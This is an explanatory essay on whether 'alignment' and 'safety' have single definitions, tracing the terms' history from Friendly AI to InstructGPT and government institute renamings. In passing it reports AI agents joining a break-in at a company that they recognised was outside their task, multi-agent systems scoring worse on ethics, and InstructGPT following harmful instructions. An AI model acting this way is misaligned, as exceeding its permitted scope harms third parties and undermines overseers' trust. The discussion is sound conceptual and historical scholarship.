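# Whether AI alignment and AI safety have one definition or several competing conceptions

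## What is being asked when someone asks for the definition of aligned or safe AI?

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values. AI safety is the broader effort to keep such systems from causing harm, and it includes alignment research as well as work on robustness, testing for dangerous abilities, and governance. Both terms appear in research papers, company policies and legislation, often with no more explanation than this, which leaves open questions such as whose intentions and which harms matter. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether each term names one concept with a single definition or a family of rival conceptions.

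Suppose a landlord tells an AI assistant to write a letter that will persuade a tenant to move out before her lease ends, and to put nothing false in it. The assistant writes a truthful letter, and the tenant, who had every right to stay, leaves and cannot find another flat she can afford. If "aligned" means doing what the user wants, the assistant is clearly aligned. If it means acting in keeping with human values generally, or with the tenant's interests as well as the landlord's, the assistant probably isn't. Whether it is safe also depends on the definition, since nothing malfunctioned and nobody lost control of anything, but its letter harmed the tenant. Two observers could agree on every fact of the case and still give opposite verdicts, and to resolve their disagreement they would have to find out what each means by "aligned" and "safe".

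### Concepts, conceptions and two things they are not

Political philosophers approach disputes of this sort by distinguishing a concept from the rival conceptions of it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls starts from the observation that people disagree about which principles should govern their society. A utilitarian wants institutions to produce the greatest total welfare, while an opponent puts equal liberties ahead of the total. They hold different conceptions of justice, meaning different sets of principles for assigning rights and duties and for dividing up the benefits of cooperation. But both can accept the same concept of justice, which is that institutions are just when they draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. They can agree on this because each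 can still decide what counts as "arbitrary" or "proper". Rawls, who credits the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart with the idea, identifies the concept by the role that all the rival sets of principles play. He says that the distinction itself "settles no important questions".

Ronald Dworkin used the distinction between a concept and a conception in a 1972 essay for The New York Review of Books, which argued against the view that the broad clauses of the US Constitution cover only the cases their drafters had in mind. In his example, a father tells his children not to treat others unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he never thought of. If one of them later convinces him that an act he had considered fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction always covered it. He has appealed to the concept of fairness. If he had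 told them to settle hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian ethics, he would have given them a conception of fairness, and his own view would decide those cases. Dworkin reads the ban on "cruel and unusual" punishment as an appeal to the concept of cruelty, so a court may ask whether execution is cruel even though the drafters took it for granted.

A manager who tells her engineers to release only safe models may have a particular list of tests in mind and use "safe" to mean passing them. The engineers can then reasonably ask her for the definition. If she is instead appealing to the concept of safety, she has no further definition to give them. She may have a theory of what safety requires, but it has no special standing, and the engineers have to work out and defend their own.

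For Dworkin, a group shares a concept only if its members agree on a good number of standard cases, which they use as benchmarks for the controversial ones. AI has at least some candidates for standard cases. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the evaluation organisation METR called a "misalignment incident". The agents recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope of their task and took part anyway. Few people would call those agents aligned, however they define the word. It is less clear whether there are enough such cases, and even in older debates people may not share a concept. King (2012), in *Concepts, Conceptions, and Principles of Justice*, points out that reasonable people may disagree about the concept of justice itself, as well as about conceptions of it.

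Vagueness is a different problem. "Youth" is vague because no precise age marks its end, and Skillful Reasoning's *Definitions and Conceptual Analysis* gives the usual remedy, which is to pick an age and define the word by it. "Aligned" is vague too, since systems follow their users' wishes to varying degrees and nobody has settled how much is enough. But the landlord's assistant obeyed fully, so a more precise threshold would not resolve the disagreement between the two observers. Dworkin thinks the constitutional clauses look vague only to someone who mistakes them for unfinished conceptions. If the drafters were invoking a concept, adding detail would not have made the clauses more precise.

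A clash of conceptions also differs from polysemy, in which one word has several related meanings. Someone who says the paper is in the printer and someone who says the paper is under peer review don't disagree, because they mean different things by "paper". If two observers disagree about whether an assistant is aligned when it followed its user's instructions but seriously harmed others, a rough test is to replace "aligned" with two longer phrases, "follows its user's instructions" and "does no serious harm to others", and see whether the argument stops. Both observers will agree that the assistant did the first and failed at the second. If that satisfies them, they were using one word for two things. If they still argue about which of the two a developer must achieve before calling a system aligned, they seem more likely to have rival conceptions. The test is only rough because a sceptic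 can reply that they are now arguing about policy rather than about the word's meaning.

### Four things a definition can do

People who ask for a definition of aligned or safe AI may want different kinds of definition, and the meaning of the claim that there is only one depends on which kind they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes descriptive, stipulative and explicative definitions, among others. Swartz's *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings* (1997) also lists operational definitions.

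A descriptive definition reports what people mean by a word, and a bad fit with usage counts against it. A definition may fit well enough to have no actual counterexamples. A closer fit rules out possible counterexamples too, and the closest also captures the word's sense. On a common view about names of natural kinds, "Water is H2O" has no possible counterexamples, but it doesn't capture the sense of "water". The difference between actual and possible counterexamples matters more than usual for alignment, because a definition could classify every existing assistant correctly and still misclassify a system that nobody has built yet.

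As a report of usage, "there is one definition" is a factual claim about speakers, and it looks doubtful. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, collect definitions given in passing in the machine learning literature. Some require AI to act in accordance with human values, some with the goals and values its designers envisioned, and some with the social norms of a user community. These requirements can conflict when designers, users and everybody else want different things. Someone reporting usage would also have to say which of two concepts they are describing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, borrow a distinction between the manifest concept, which people think they are applying, and the operative concept, which governs how they apply the word in practice. They think most AI safety researchers would probably agree that their field is about preventing harm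 from AI, yet many treat research on bias or privacy as marginal to it.

An author can also stipulate a meaning. The encyclopedia's example is "raimex", stipulated to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can object that raimexes are not really like that. Likewise, a paper may stipulate that a model is "aligned" if it prefers one set of answers to another. The term then has one definition within that paper, but this doesn't show that other papers define it the same way. A problem arises when a reader takes the conclusion "the model is aligned" out of the paper and understands "aligned" in its ordinary sense.

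To operationalise a word is to identify a property with the result of a specified test. Alan Turing did something like this when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. To claim that aligned or safe AI has one definition, in this sense, is to claim that one test has authority or that all reasonable tests agree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) challenges that kind of claim for artificial general intelligence, where the same system qualifies under some operational definitions and not under others. The article takes this as a sign that the term is contested rather than immature. That does not quite follow, since two thermometers can disagree because one of them is broken. To show that a concept is contested, one would need tests that still disagree after their users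 have corrected all the mistakes they can find.

That leaves what Rudolf Carnap called explication, in which someone replaces a loose notion with an exact one that keeps its central uses and stipulates the rest. The standard example comes from set theory. Mathematicians need one thing from an ordered pair:

⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ if and only if x = u and y = v.

Mathematicians need a definition of the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ that makes two pairs equal only when their first members match and their second members match. Defining the pair as the set {{x}, {x, y}} achieves this. It also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which was no part of the ordinary idea, but this doesn't bother mathematicians because the definition serves its purpose. The set {{y}, {x, y}} would have served equally well, so an explication can succeed completely without being the only possible one. Someone who claims that alignment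 has one definition in this sense must first say what purpose the word should serve, then show that no rival definition serves it as well. Mathematicians agreed on the purpose in advance, whereas much of the disagreement about alignment is about what purpose the word should serve.

### What is aligned, and to what?

"Aligned", like "parallel", describes a relation between two things, so calling an AI aligned is incomplete without saying what it is aligned with. Jha and colleagues therefore ask, of any claim that an AI is aligned, what must meet the target and what the target properties are. The three alignment ideals they find in the literature differ on both. One researcher may be talking about a model's measurable behaviour, another about the goal that some future system would pursue, and another about a product in its social setting.

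The possible targets vary just as much. Großmann draws on earlier work that distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. The landlord's assistant did what he instructed and intended, but it may not have served his interests if the tenant goes to a lawyer. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) adds that one must also say for whom the system is aligned and to what degree, since the practical question is whether it is aligned enough.

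Another question is when the target is fixed. "Intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Someone who chooses among these afterwards can describe almost any harm as unintended, which makes misalignment a catch-all explanation for failure. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system would have counted as aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later contributed to some disaster, a standard based purely on outcomes would retroactively classify the system as misaligned. He prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable beforehand.

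This is a good argument for fixing the target in advance, but a weaker one for leaving harm out of it. A developer can decide beforehand that an aligned assistant must cause no foreseeable serious harm to third parties, and one can judge the landlord's letter by that standard without hindsight.

### Three things called safe

"Safe" looks like a simpler word, but people apply it to a model, to a deployed system and to a field of research.

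A model is a trained network considered by itself. Developers who call a model safe usually mean something about its dispositions, for instance that it refuses to help with weapons. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety similarly, but for systems, as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. This definition covers only unintended outcomes, and the landlord intended the tenant to leave, so her departure arguably does not count against the assistant.

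A deployed system is the model together with its tools, its permissions, the people who use it and the place where they use it, so the same model can be safe in one deployment and unsafe in another. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports that participants in a National Science Foundation workshop found no single concise definition of safety but agreed that it depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory, for example, does less harm than the same robot spilling it in the home of a person who needs assistance. The participants also noted that the word has different meanings across engineering. For programming languages it can mean type safety (roughly, that a program never treats one kind of data as another), for generative AI an absence of made-up answers, and for autonomous aircraft the avoidance of collisions.

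A system of several models may not be aligned even if each model in it tests well. Großmann reports that Shen and colleagues compared single models with organisations of several models, all trained to follow the published constitution of Anthropic's Claude. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively but did worse on the ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that neither this experiment nor the others he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so part of the failure may have come from the agents themselves.

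Someone asking for a definition of AI safety may also mean the research field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find no consensus in practice about which research topics belong to it, and they propose that a project belongs if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Because this definition classifies research projects rather than AI systems, even a flawless definition of the field would not settle whether the landlord's assistant is safe. A project can belong to the field without achieving anything, and a spam filter can be safe even if no safety researcher has looked at it.

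### The candidate answers

With these distinctions in hand, "does alignment, or safety, have one definition?" has at least four possible answers.

1. One definition already exists, and competent speakers follow it even if they state it badly.
2. Usage is untidy, but people should adopt one definition because of what it would do for them.
3. There is one concept, of which people hold rival conceptions.
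4. There are several concepts under one word.

The answer may differ between "aligned" and "safe", and even among the three things called safe. Some of the four answers are also compatible with each other. For example, someone may think that a word currently covers several concepts and, for that reason, want everyone to adopt a single definition.

Counterexamples from usage can refute the claim that one definition already exists, but not a proposal to adopt one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a definition of safety using conceptual engineering, the method of revising a concept so that it serves its purposes better. LaCroix proposes a structural definition for alignment. On his definition, the value alignment problem can arise when a person delegates a task to an AI agent and either the agent's objective function (the formal statement of what it optimises) is misaligned with the person's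 true objective, or one of them has information the other lacks. Using the word "misaligned" here is acceptable because LaCroix is defining a class of problems, but it leaves alignment itself undefined.

Anyone who thinks there is one concept of alignment needs a formula that the rival camps can all accept but interpret differently. "In accordance with human intentions or values" might be such a formula, as "a proper balance between competing claims" is for justice. Some would add that the disagreement over interpretation is permanent, as with the terms W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts.

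Jha and colleagues reject the idea of a single unifying ideal as "simply implausible". They argue that some interventions advance one ideal of alignment while setting back another, so the ideals are incompatible in the way that "red all over" and "green all over" are. If they are right about the interventions, no single conception can contain all the ideals, but the competing camps could still share a concept. A utilitarian and a defender of equal liberties will also recommend incompatible laws, and Rawls still takes them to be disagreeing about justice. Similarly, red all over and green all over exclude each other because both answer the question of what colour a thing is. To establish that there are several concepts, one would have to show that the camps are answering different questions, because they recognise different benchmark cases or want to use the word "aligned" for different purposes.

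## How have the words alignment and safety changed since they were first used of AI?

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really desire. His worry was that a machine would do what its makers asked for rather than what they wanted. Researchers began calling this problem "alignment" or "safety" decades later, and then used both words for other problems as well.

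### From friendly AI to aligned AI

One early name was "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) used it for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. He thought such systems might quickly go far beyond human ability and that the future of humanity was at stake. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

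For Yudkowsky, the AI's behaviour had to match what was actually good for people. He admitted that twenty futurists would give twenty accounts of what that was, and he tried to remove some of the disagreement by letting the friendly action depend on the facts. He imagined a planet where political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would choose whichever side causes fewer. This only works when the parties share the underlying goal, and Yudkowsky conceded that he couldn't think of an interesting real dispute that was so tidy. He also wrote that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had got it wrong. His standard was therefore not the programmers' instructions, although he also wanted real systems to be sensitive to their programmers' intentions.

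Outsiders tended to hear "friendly" in its everyday sense. Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* quotes a reader who remembers Yudkowsky switching to "aligned" and "unaligned" because of this confusion, and the blog points to a talk he gave at Stanford in 2016. But others were already using the word by then. In November 2014, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, warned in an online debate about the dangers of AI that a machine's utility function, or objective function, might not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race (Russell 2014, *Of myths and moonshine*). In this usage, the function a human designer writes has to be aligned with the values of humanity as a whole, which Russell said were very hard to pin down. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied threats to human survival, reposted the passage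 as a description of its own position.

Russell thought the problem also applied to machines short of superintelligence. In a later piece for the website Edge, he wrote that self-driving cars and domestic robots would need to share a good deal of the human value system. He complained that AI researchers treated the utility function as someone else's responsibility, so when a machine made terrible decisions, they could blame the function and still call the machine excellent. He suggested that machines learn values by watching people. For example, a robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, without coming to want coffee itself.

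On 23 December 2014, less than six weeks after Russell's first piece, MIRI announced the report *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In the report, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. This definition applies to the whole system rather than its utility function. It also covers only smarter-than-human systems, so Russell's coffee robot could not count as aligned however well it behaved.

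Soares and Fallenstein use "aligned" in both a broad and a narrow sense in the report that defined it. Their three challenges are to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, to specify beneficial goals formally, and to make the agent cooperate with programmers who want to correct it. "Aligned" by their definition means something close to success at all three. They use the narrower sense when they write that reliable and error-tolerant designs are only beneficial if they are aligned with human interests, which makes alignment one requirement alongside reliability and error tolerance.

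It is hard to say whether Russell borrowed from MIRI or MIRI from Russell. The 2009 edition of Russell's textbook had already discussed Friendly AI, so he knew MIRI's ideas, but his piece appeared before MIRI's report. A Language Log post identifies a much earlier parallel in a 1976 article by the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt, who wrote about people keeping their conduct in alignment with cultural expectations. The post describes this as exactly the AI sense, but reports no sign that Yudkowsky had read them. The resemblance is partial, because Stokes and Hewitt were describing how people smooth over breaches with excuses and apologies, whereas Russell and MIRI wanted to prevent breaches before a machine was switched on.

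The phrase then spread beyond this small group. In April 2015, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* told general readers that Russell wanted machines to remain "aligned with human values". The article also quotes an open letter he had drafted that January, calling for AI systems that do what we want. Being aligned with human values and doing what we want are different targets, but the article doesn't separate them.

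In 2016 Russell received a grant of over $5.5 million for a new research centre at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute listed value alignment among its main objectives. In MIRI's second research agenda, published that year, Taylor (2016) explored eight research areas for aligning advanced machine learning systems and noted that many of them already interested the wider machine learning community. The agenda now dealt with extensions of systems that engineers were building. Although it was an alignment agenda, it also included work on making systems safe when their objective is imperfectly aligned.

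### From superintelligence to products

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave the word "alignment" a practical use. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next piece of text on the internet, so it didn't reliably follow instructions. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger gives the example of a user who wants the French word for "apple". The user could get it by typing a short list of fruits with their French names and leaving the last translation blank for GPT-3 to fill in. The model could already do the task but lacked the disposition to do it when asked.

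Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried to supply that disposition in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. They argued that making language models bigger does not by itself make them better at following a user's intent, and described such models as not aligned with their users. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good responses and to rank models' responses. They trained one model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce responses that this model would score highly. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

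Ouyang and colleagues aligned the text output of an existing product, GPT-3. Their official goal was for it to follow the user's intentions, including implicit ones, such as the wish not to receive false or toxic answers. But they acknowledged that their method aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. They also reported that the models usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. InstructGPT counted as better aligned partly because it did what people told it, whereas Yudkowsky's Friendly AI was supposed to do the right thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was.

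The standard of proof changed too. Soares and Fallenstein had insisted that it is not enough for a system to seem to meet their challenges, and that people also need a theoretical understanding of why they should trust it. The main evidence in the InstructGPT paper is that people liked the answers, which is reasonable evidence about a chatbot's helpfulness but would not have satisfied MIRI. Krueger argues that when companies call a model aligned today, they mean that it seems aligned to them.

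Krueger says the meaning of alignment slid from getting a model to *want* to do what we want to simply getting it to do what we want. On his account, alignment concerns only what an AI wants, so an aligned AI can still fail at a task through ignorance. His description fits much of what happened after GPT-3, but the original meaning was less neat than it suggests. Soares and Fallenstein's definition requires a system to pursue beneficial goals *reliably*, which they say depends on knowing how to design agents that reason well, so a well-meaning but incompetent superintelligence would not have met it.

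Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, ask why people came to think that language models ought to be aligned in the first place. They separate four uses of the word:

1. A technical use in sequence modelling. In machine translation, for instance, aligning two sentences means matching up their words.
2. A use for judging the outputs of a model that has had only its initial training.
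3. A use for fine-tuning, in which developers bring in values from outside to manage unwanted behaviour.
4. A use in philosophical discussions of existential risk, where the ethical stakes become extreme.

This list covers current uses and is not in chronological order. The existential use comes last, though it was central to MIRI's definition in 2014, years before anyone fine-tuned GPT-3.

Schwerzmann and Campolo trace the ethical demand to a gap between two kinds of norm. A language model learns statistical norms, which describe what text usually comes next. Its users expect it to behave as it *ought* to in their setting, but the text that usually comes next on the internet may be abusive or false. Alignment is supposed to close this gap. Hristova, Magee and Soldatic, in *The problem of alignment*, similarly describe alignment as laying a normative structure over a statistical model. They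 examined how ChatGPT redacted language it treated as anomalous in passages from James Joyce's *Ulysses*, a novel to which such language is essential.

The account works well for GPT-3 and its successors. It can't fully explain where the demand came from, because Russell and MIRI worried about machines that pursue explicit goals, and such machines need not imitate anybody's text. In both cases, the objective that designers gave a system doesn't match the behaviour that people wanted, which is Wiener's problem. This fits Schwerzmann and Campolo's broader finding that alignment is fundamentally about control.

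They also think this focus on control weakens people's ability to make substantive ethical judgments and political decisions about living with AI. The word "alignment" doesn't always have that effect. *What ought AI do?* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, who treats AI ethics and alignment as the same problem. He says the technical side isn't hard, and that the hard part is the old political question of which rules to impose and who gets to decide.

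### How the two words traded places

The origin of "AI safety" is harder to date. Interest in safe AI predates organised worry about superintelligence. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked in *The First Law of Robotics* how software agents could avoid harming their users, and warned that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe. In his 2001 abstract, Yudkowsky was concerned with human survival when he asked whether a future mind would be "safe or uncaring".

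Krueger, a founding research director of the British government's AI institute, dates the adoption of "AI safety" as a label to around 2015. He thinks people worried about extinction chose it partly to make their work respectable, since the phrase also covered problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing.

His example of this broadening is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. It is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its recurring example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid vases, stop looking for messes because its designers rewarded it for seeing none, or stick a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting. Amodei and colleagues said researchers could discuss such accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. But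 the problems also apply to much more powerful systems, so a reader could take the paper as ordinary engineering or as early work on preventing catastrophe.

The broader label no longer identified the specific concern of the people who had promoted it. Some of them began to say "AI existential safety" instead, and others used "alignment" as the more specific term. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger noted that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common name for technical work on existential risk, but that "AI alignment" had become more popular and more specific to that work.

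After language models succeeded, the connotations of the two words reversed. "Alignment" became a name for a normal part of product development, while "safety" again became shorthand for worries about extinction, though it also kept its wider uses. Krueger recalls a researcher recently telling him that he just does alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

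One participant's recollection in a single conversation is weak evidence that a whole field changed its usage. The published texts support the claim about "alignment", since MIRI's definition clearly differs from OpenAI's. They give less support to the claim that "safety" returned to an earlier meaning, because governments and many researchers were broadening the word during the same years.

### Concept creep

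*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) is the fullest study of the widening. It takes the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that concepts connected with harm tend to expand over time. One of his examples is bullying, a word researchers in the 1970s used for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. The concept later expanded vertically, to include milder cases such as unintended or one-off acts, and horizontally, to include new kinds of case such as shunning, online abuse and the behaviour of adults at work.

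To show that "safety" has expanded in the same way, Fearnley and Habli start with the definition from safety science, where safety usually means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They give three reasons. Many people regard AI safety as a branch or descendant of safety engineering. International standards for electronic equipment and road vehicles already use the definition. And safety scientists broadly agree on what the word means, which makes later changes easier to see.

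They find two main horizontal expansions. One adds systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software or the erosion of democratic institutions. When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute, it listed systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the matters relevant to safety. The other adds existential risk. The vertical expansion concerns health. Safety engineers traditionally looked at death, injury and severe psychological damage, but some AI researchers now want safety tests to cover a chatbot's effect on its users' emotional wellbeing.

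The expansion of "safety" to include systemic injustice drew in AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as discrimination. Some wanted the word to cover their concerns too. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* in 2023 that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. Others kept their distance from the people using the word. Fearnley and Habli count the linguist Emily Bender among the researchers who question what the "AI safety" community contributes. In a 2023 essay, Bender objected to talk of a "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety, which implies that they were once one group.

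After the international AI Safety Summit of 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is good or bad overall, but they list effects of both kinds. One benefit is that a broader concept encourages developers to consider a wider range of risks, how they interact, and the trade-offs between them. It could also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear engineers invented safety cases more than sixty years ago, and most deal with physical harm. If "safe" can refer to many kinds of harm, a developer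 has to state which ones the argument covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. This second benefit partly makes up for a problem the expansion caused, because "safe" alone no longer specifies which harms are meant.

The drawbacks include overloaded terms and conflict between factions. Researchers who work on reliability may not want to be associated with the movements that promote concern about extinction, such as effective altruism. The line between safety, ethics and governance also blurs, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for what. And if safety isn't distinguished from other good properties, a company can present a general improvement in its model's abilities as progress on safety, which critics call safetywashing.

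### Is safety engineering the right starting point?

Haslam tracked changes in the same concepts over time, whereas Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they also compare safety in general with AI safety. This difference matters most for existential risk, because people who feared human extinction were among those who made the phrase "AI safety" popular, and they already had that fear when they did so. It would be concept creep if engineers had first used the phrase for physical accidents and then gradually stretched it to cover extinction. Fearnley and Habli quote a 2024 study which found that AI safety practitioners are generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events, but this interest could be the community's central concern at least as easily as a recent addition.

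The catastrophic sense of "AI safety" was arguably already present when the term became the name of a field, but calling it the original sense would go too far. Weld and Etzioni wanted safe software agents in 1994, and the harms they had in mind were small. If the history starts with the naming of the field, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a case of vertical creep, since it extended a term associated with human extinction to harms as minor as a broken vase. Fearnley and Habli's choice of baseline therefore determines which of the two senses counts as the later one.

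Fearnley and Habli describe the expansion of safety's scope as a direct consequence of technological progress, because newer systems can cause harms that older ones couldn't. This is plausible for emotional dependence on chatbots, which required chatbots that people wanted to talk to. It is much less plausible for existential risk, since Yudkowsky wrote about that in 2001, when no system came close to posing it. Krueger's explanation, that people chose a broad word to win acceptance, fits that period better. Fearnley and Habli do recognise that the scope of safety is political, and they call for further study of the political causes.

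The rest of their case doesn't depend on the baseline. Systemic injustice and everyday emotional wellbeing are additions whether the history starts with safety engineers or with people worried about extinction. Their baseline is also the right one for a manufacturer who puts AI into a car, because that manufacturer already works under standards that use the engineering definition. For that manufacturer, the newer uses of "safe" are an expansion.

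### The institutes drop the word

In 2025 two governments narrowed the scope of their safety work, the opposite of concept creep. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The new remit had no obvious place for systemic discrimination, which the government had earlier called relevant to safety.

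The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* calls the change a pivot away from "safety" under President Trump. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the centre says it measures "demonstrable risks", and it studies whether hostile actors could misuse AI to develop chemical or biological weapons. Krueger links the new vocabulary to politics. Much early safety work on language models dealt with racial and gender bias, which made it easier for opponents to dismiss "AI safety" as a left-wing cause.

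Both governments kept much of the work on severe risks but stopped calling it "safety". Neither narrowed the word's definition, so the broad and narrow senses are both still used elsewhere.

The British institute has kept its 2025 name. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, also removed "Safety" from the name of its associated consortium of companies and universities in 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that the group now concentrates on measurement, adoption and innovation. It still has a task group on bias, but the term is now used for problems such as misinformation and flawed reasoning, which the task group is addressing with an intelligence research agency so that analysts can rely on language models.

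In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in the same month the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI kept testing them, and Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, still had the title of head of AI safety there. Journalists also kept using the word "safety". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that employees were answering to the White House, and its headline used the word even though the government had removed it from the centre's name.

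## Does a concept with a history resist a final definition?

The words "alignment" and "safety" have both changed their meanings in AI since 2001, and some researchers want a final definition that everyone can keep. A final definition here means one that settles how to apply a word in new cases and that nobody would later have a good reason to reopen. An old argument holds that concepts of a certain kind cannot be given such a definition. It draws on Friedrich Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) and Reinhart Koselleck's *Begriffsgeschichte* (history of concepts) *and Social History* (1979).

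None of the three writers set out the whole argument, but their claims fit together like this:

1. Some concepts bring together practices and purposes that accumulated over time.
2. People need these concepts because they hold several meanings together, so anyone who defines one by a single meaning loses part of what people use it for.
3. When such a concept also praises something complex, people can reasonably rank its parts differently, and they have no agreed method for choosing among the rankings.
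4. New circumstances keep changing what deserves the praise, so even a ranking that everyone accepted would probably not last.
5. "Aligned" and "safe", as people apply them to AI, are concepts of this kind.
6. Therefore neither has a final definition.

The fifth premise needs support of its own, since none of the three wrote about AI.

### Nietzsche on punishment

Nietzsche discusses punishment in the thirteenth section of the book's second essay. He thought that people had made offenders suffer by much the same procedures for centuries, but for very different reasons: to frighten others, to compensate the victim, to get a dangerous person out of the way, or to celebrate the defeat of an enemy. Each reason became part of the idea of punishment, so anyone who now names a single purpose for it leaves out most of the others. Koselleck quotes Nietzsche's conclusion that "only that with no history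 can be defined".

Taken literally, the remark is false, because the metre has a history and can still be defined. French scientists of the 1790s derived it from the size of the Earth, later generations used a metal bar, and since 1983 it has been the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Hardly anyone thinks that the present definition leaves out something important about metres. But Nietzsche limits his claim, in the first half of the sentence, to concepts that sum up an entire process in a single sign, such as punishment. People wanted different things from punishment, and the later purposes never fully replaced the earlier ones, whereas they always wanted the metre to be a fixed length that anyone could reproduce.

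On this reading, a concept's age matters less than whether it has accumulated different purposes. "Aligned" is a young term in AI, but it already has more than one. When OpenAI began using the word for a language model that follows instructions, other people kept using it for a superintelligence that reliably pursues beneficial goals. A definition that fits one of these uses doesn't fit the other.

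### Koselleck on words and concepts

Koselleck co-edited an eight-volume historical dictionary of German political and social concepts. Some entries, such as those on "citizen", "freedom" and "equality", run to more than a hundred pages. In his 1979 essay he distinguishes such concepts from ordinary words. He says that any word can have several meanings but a speaker's use can make it unambiguous, whereas a concept "must remain ambiguous in order to be a concept".

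Koselleck's example is the state. The word "state" brings together rule, territory, lawmaking, courts, administration, taxation and an army, each of which has its own vocabulary. People need one word to talk about all these things as a whole. Defining a state as an organisation that raises taxes would be clear, but it would no longer help people think about how taxes, courts and armies belong together. Koselleck therefore thinks a concept can be clear and ambiguous at once.

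In machine translation, "alignment" is only a word in this sense, because the context removes any ambiguity. It looks more like a concept when a company calls its new model aligned and means that the model is helpful and honest, won't assist criminals, and stays under its operators' control. "Safe" also looks like a concept, now that people use it to cover so many kinds of harm.

Koselleck also shows why a description of existing cases may not capture a concept. In 1807 the Prussian statesman Karl August von Hardenberg proposed to reorganise a state that still gave different legal rights to different estates, such as the nobility. He used a newly coined German term for "citizens", though Prussians did not yet have the political rights it implied. Koselleck calls the concept a weapon against the old order and says it referred to a constitution still to come. Nobody could have defined "citizen"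 in 1807 by studying Prussian citizens, because no Prussians were yet citizens in that sense. In 2014 MIRI's researchers similarly defined "aligned" for smarter-than-human systems, which nobody had built.

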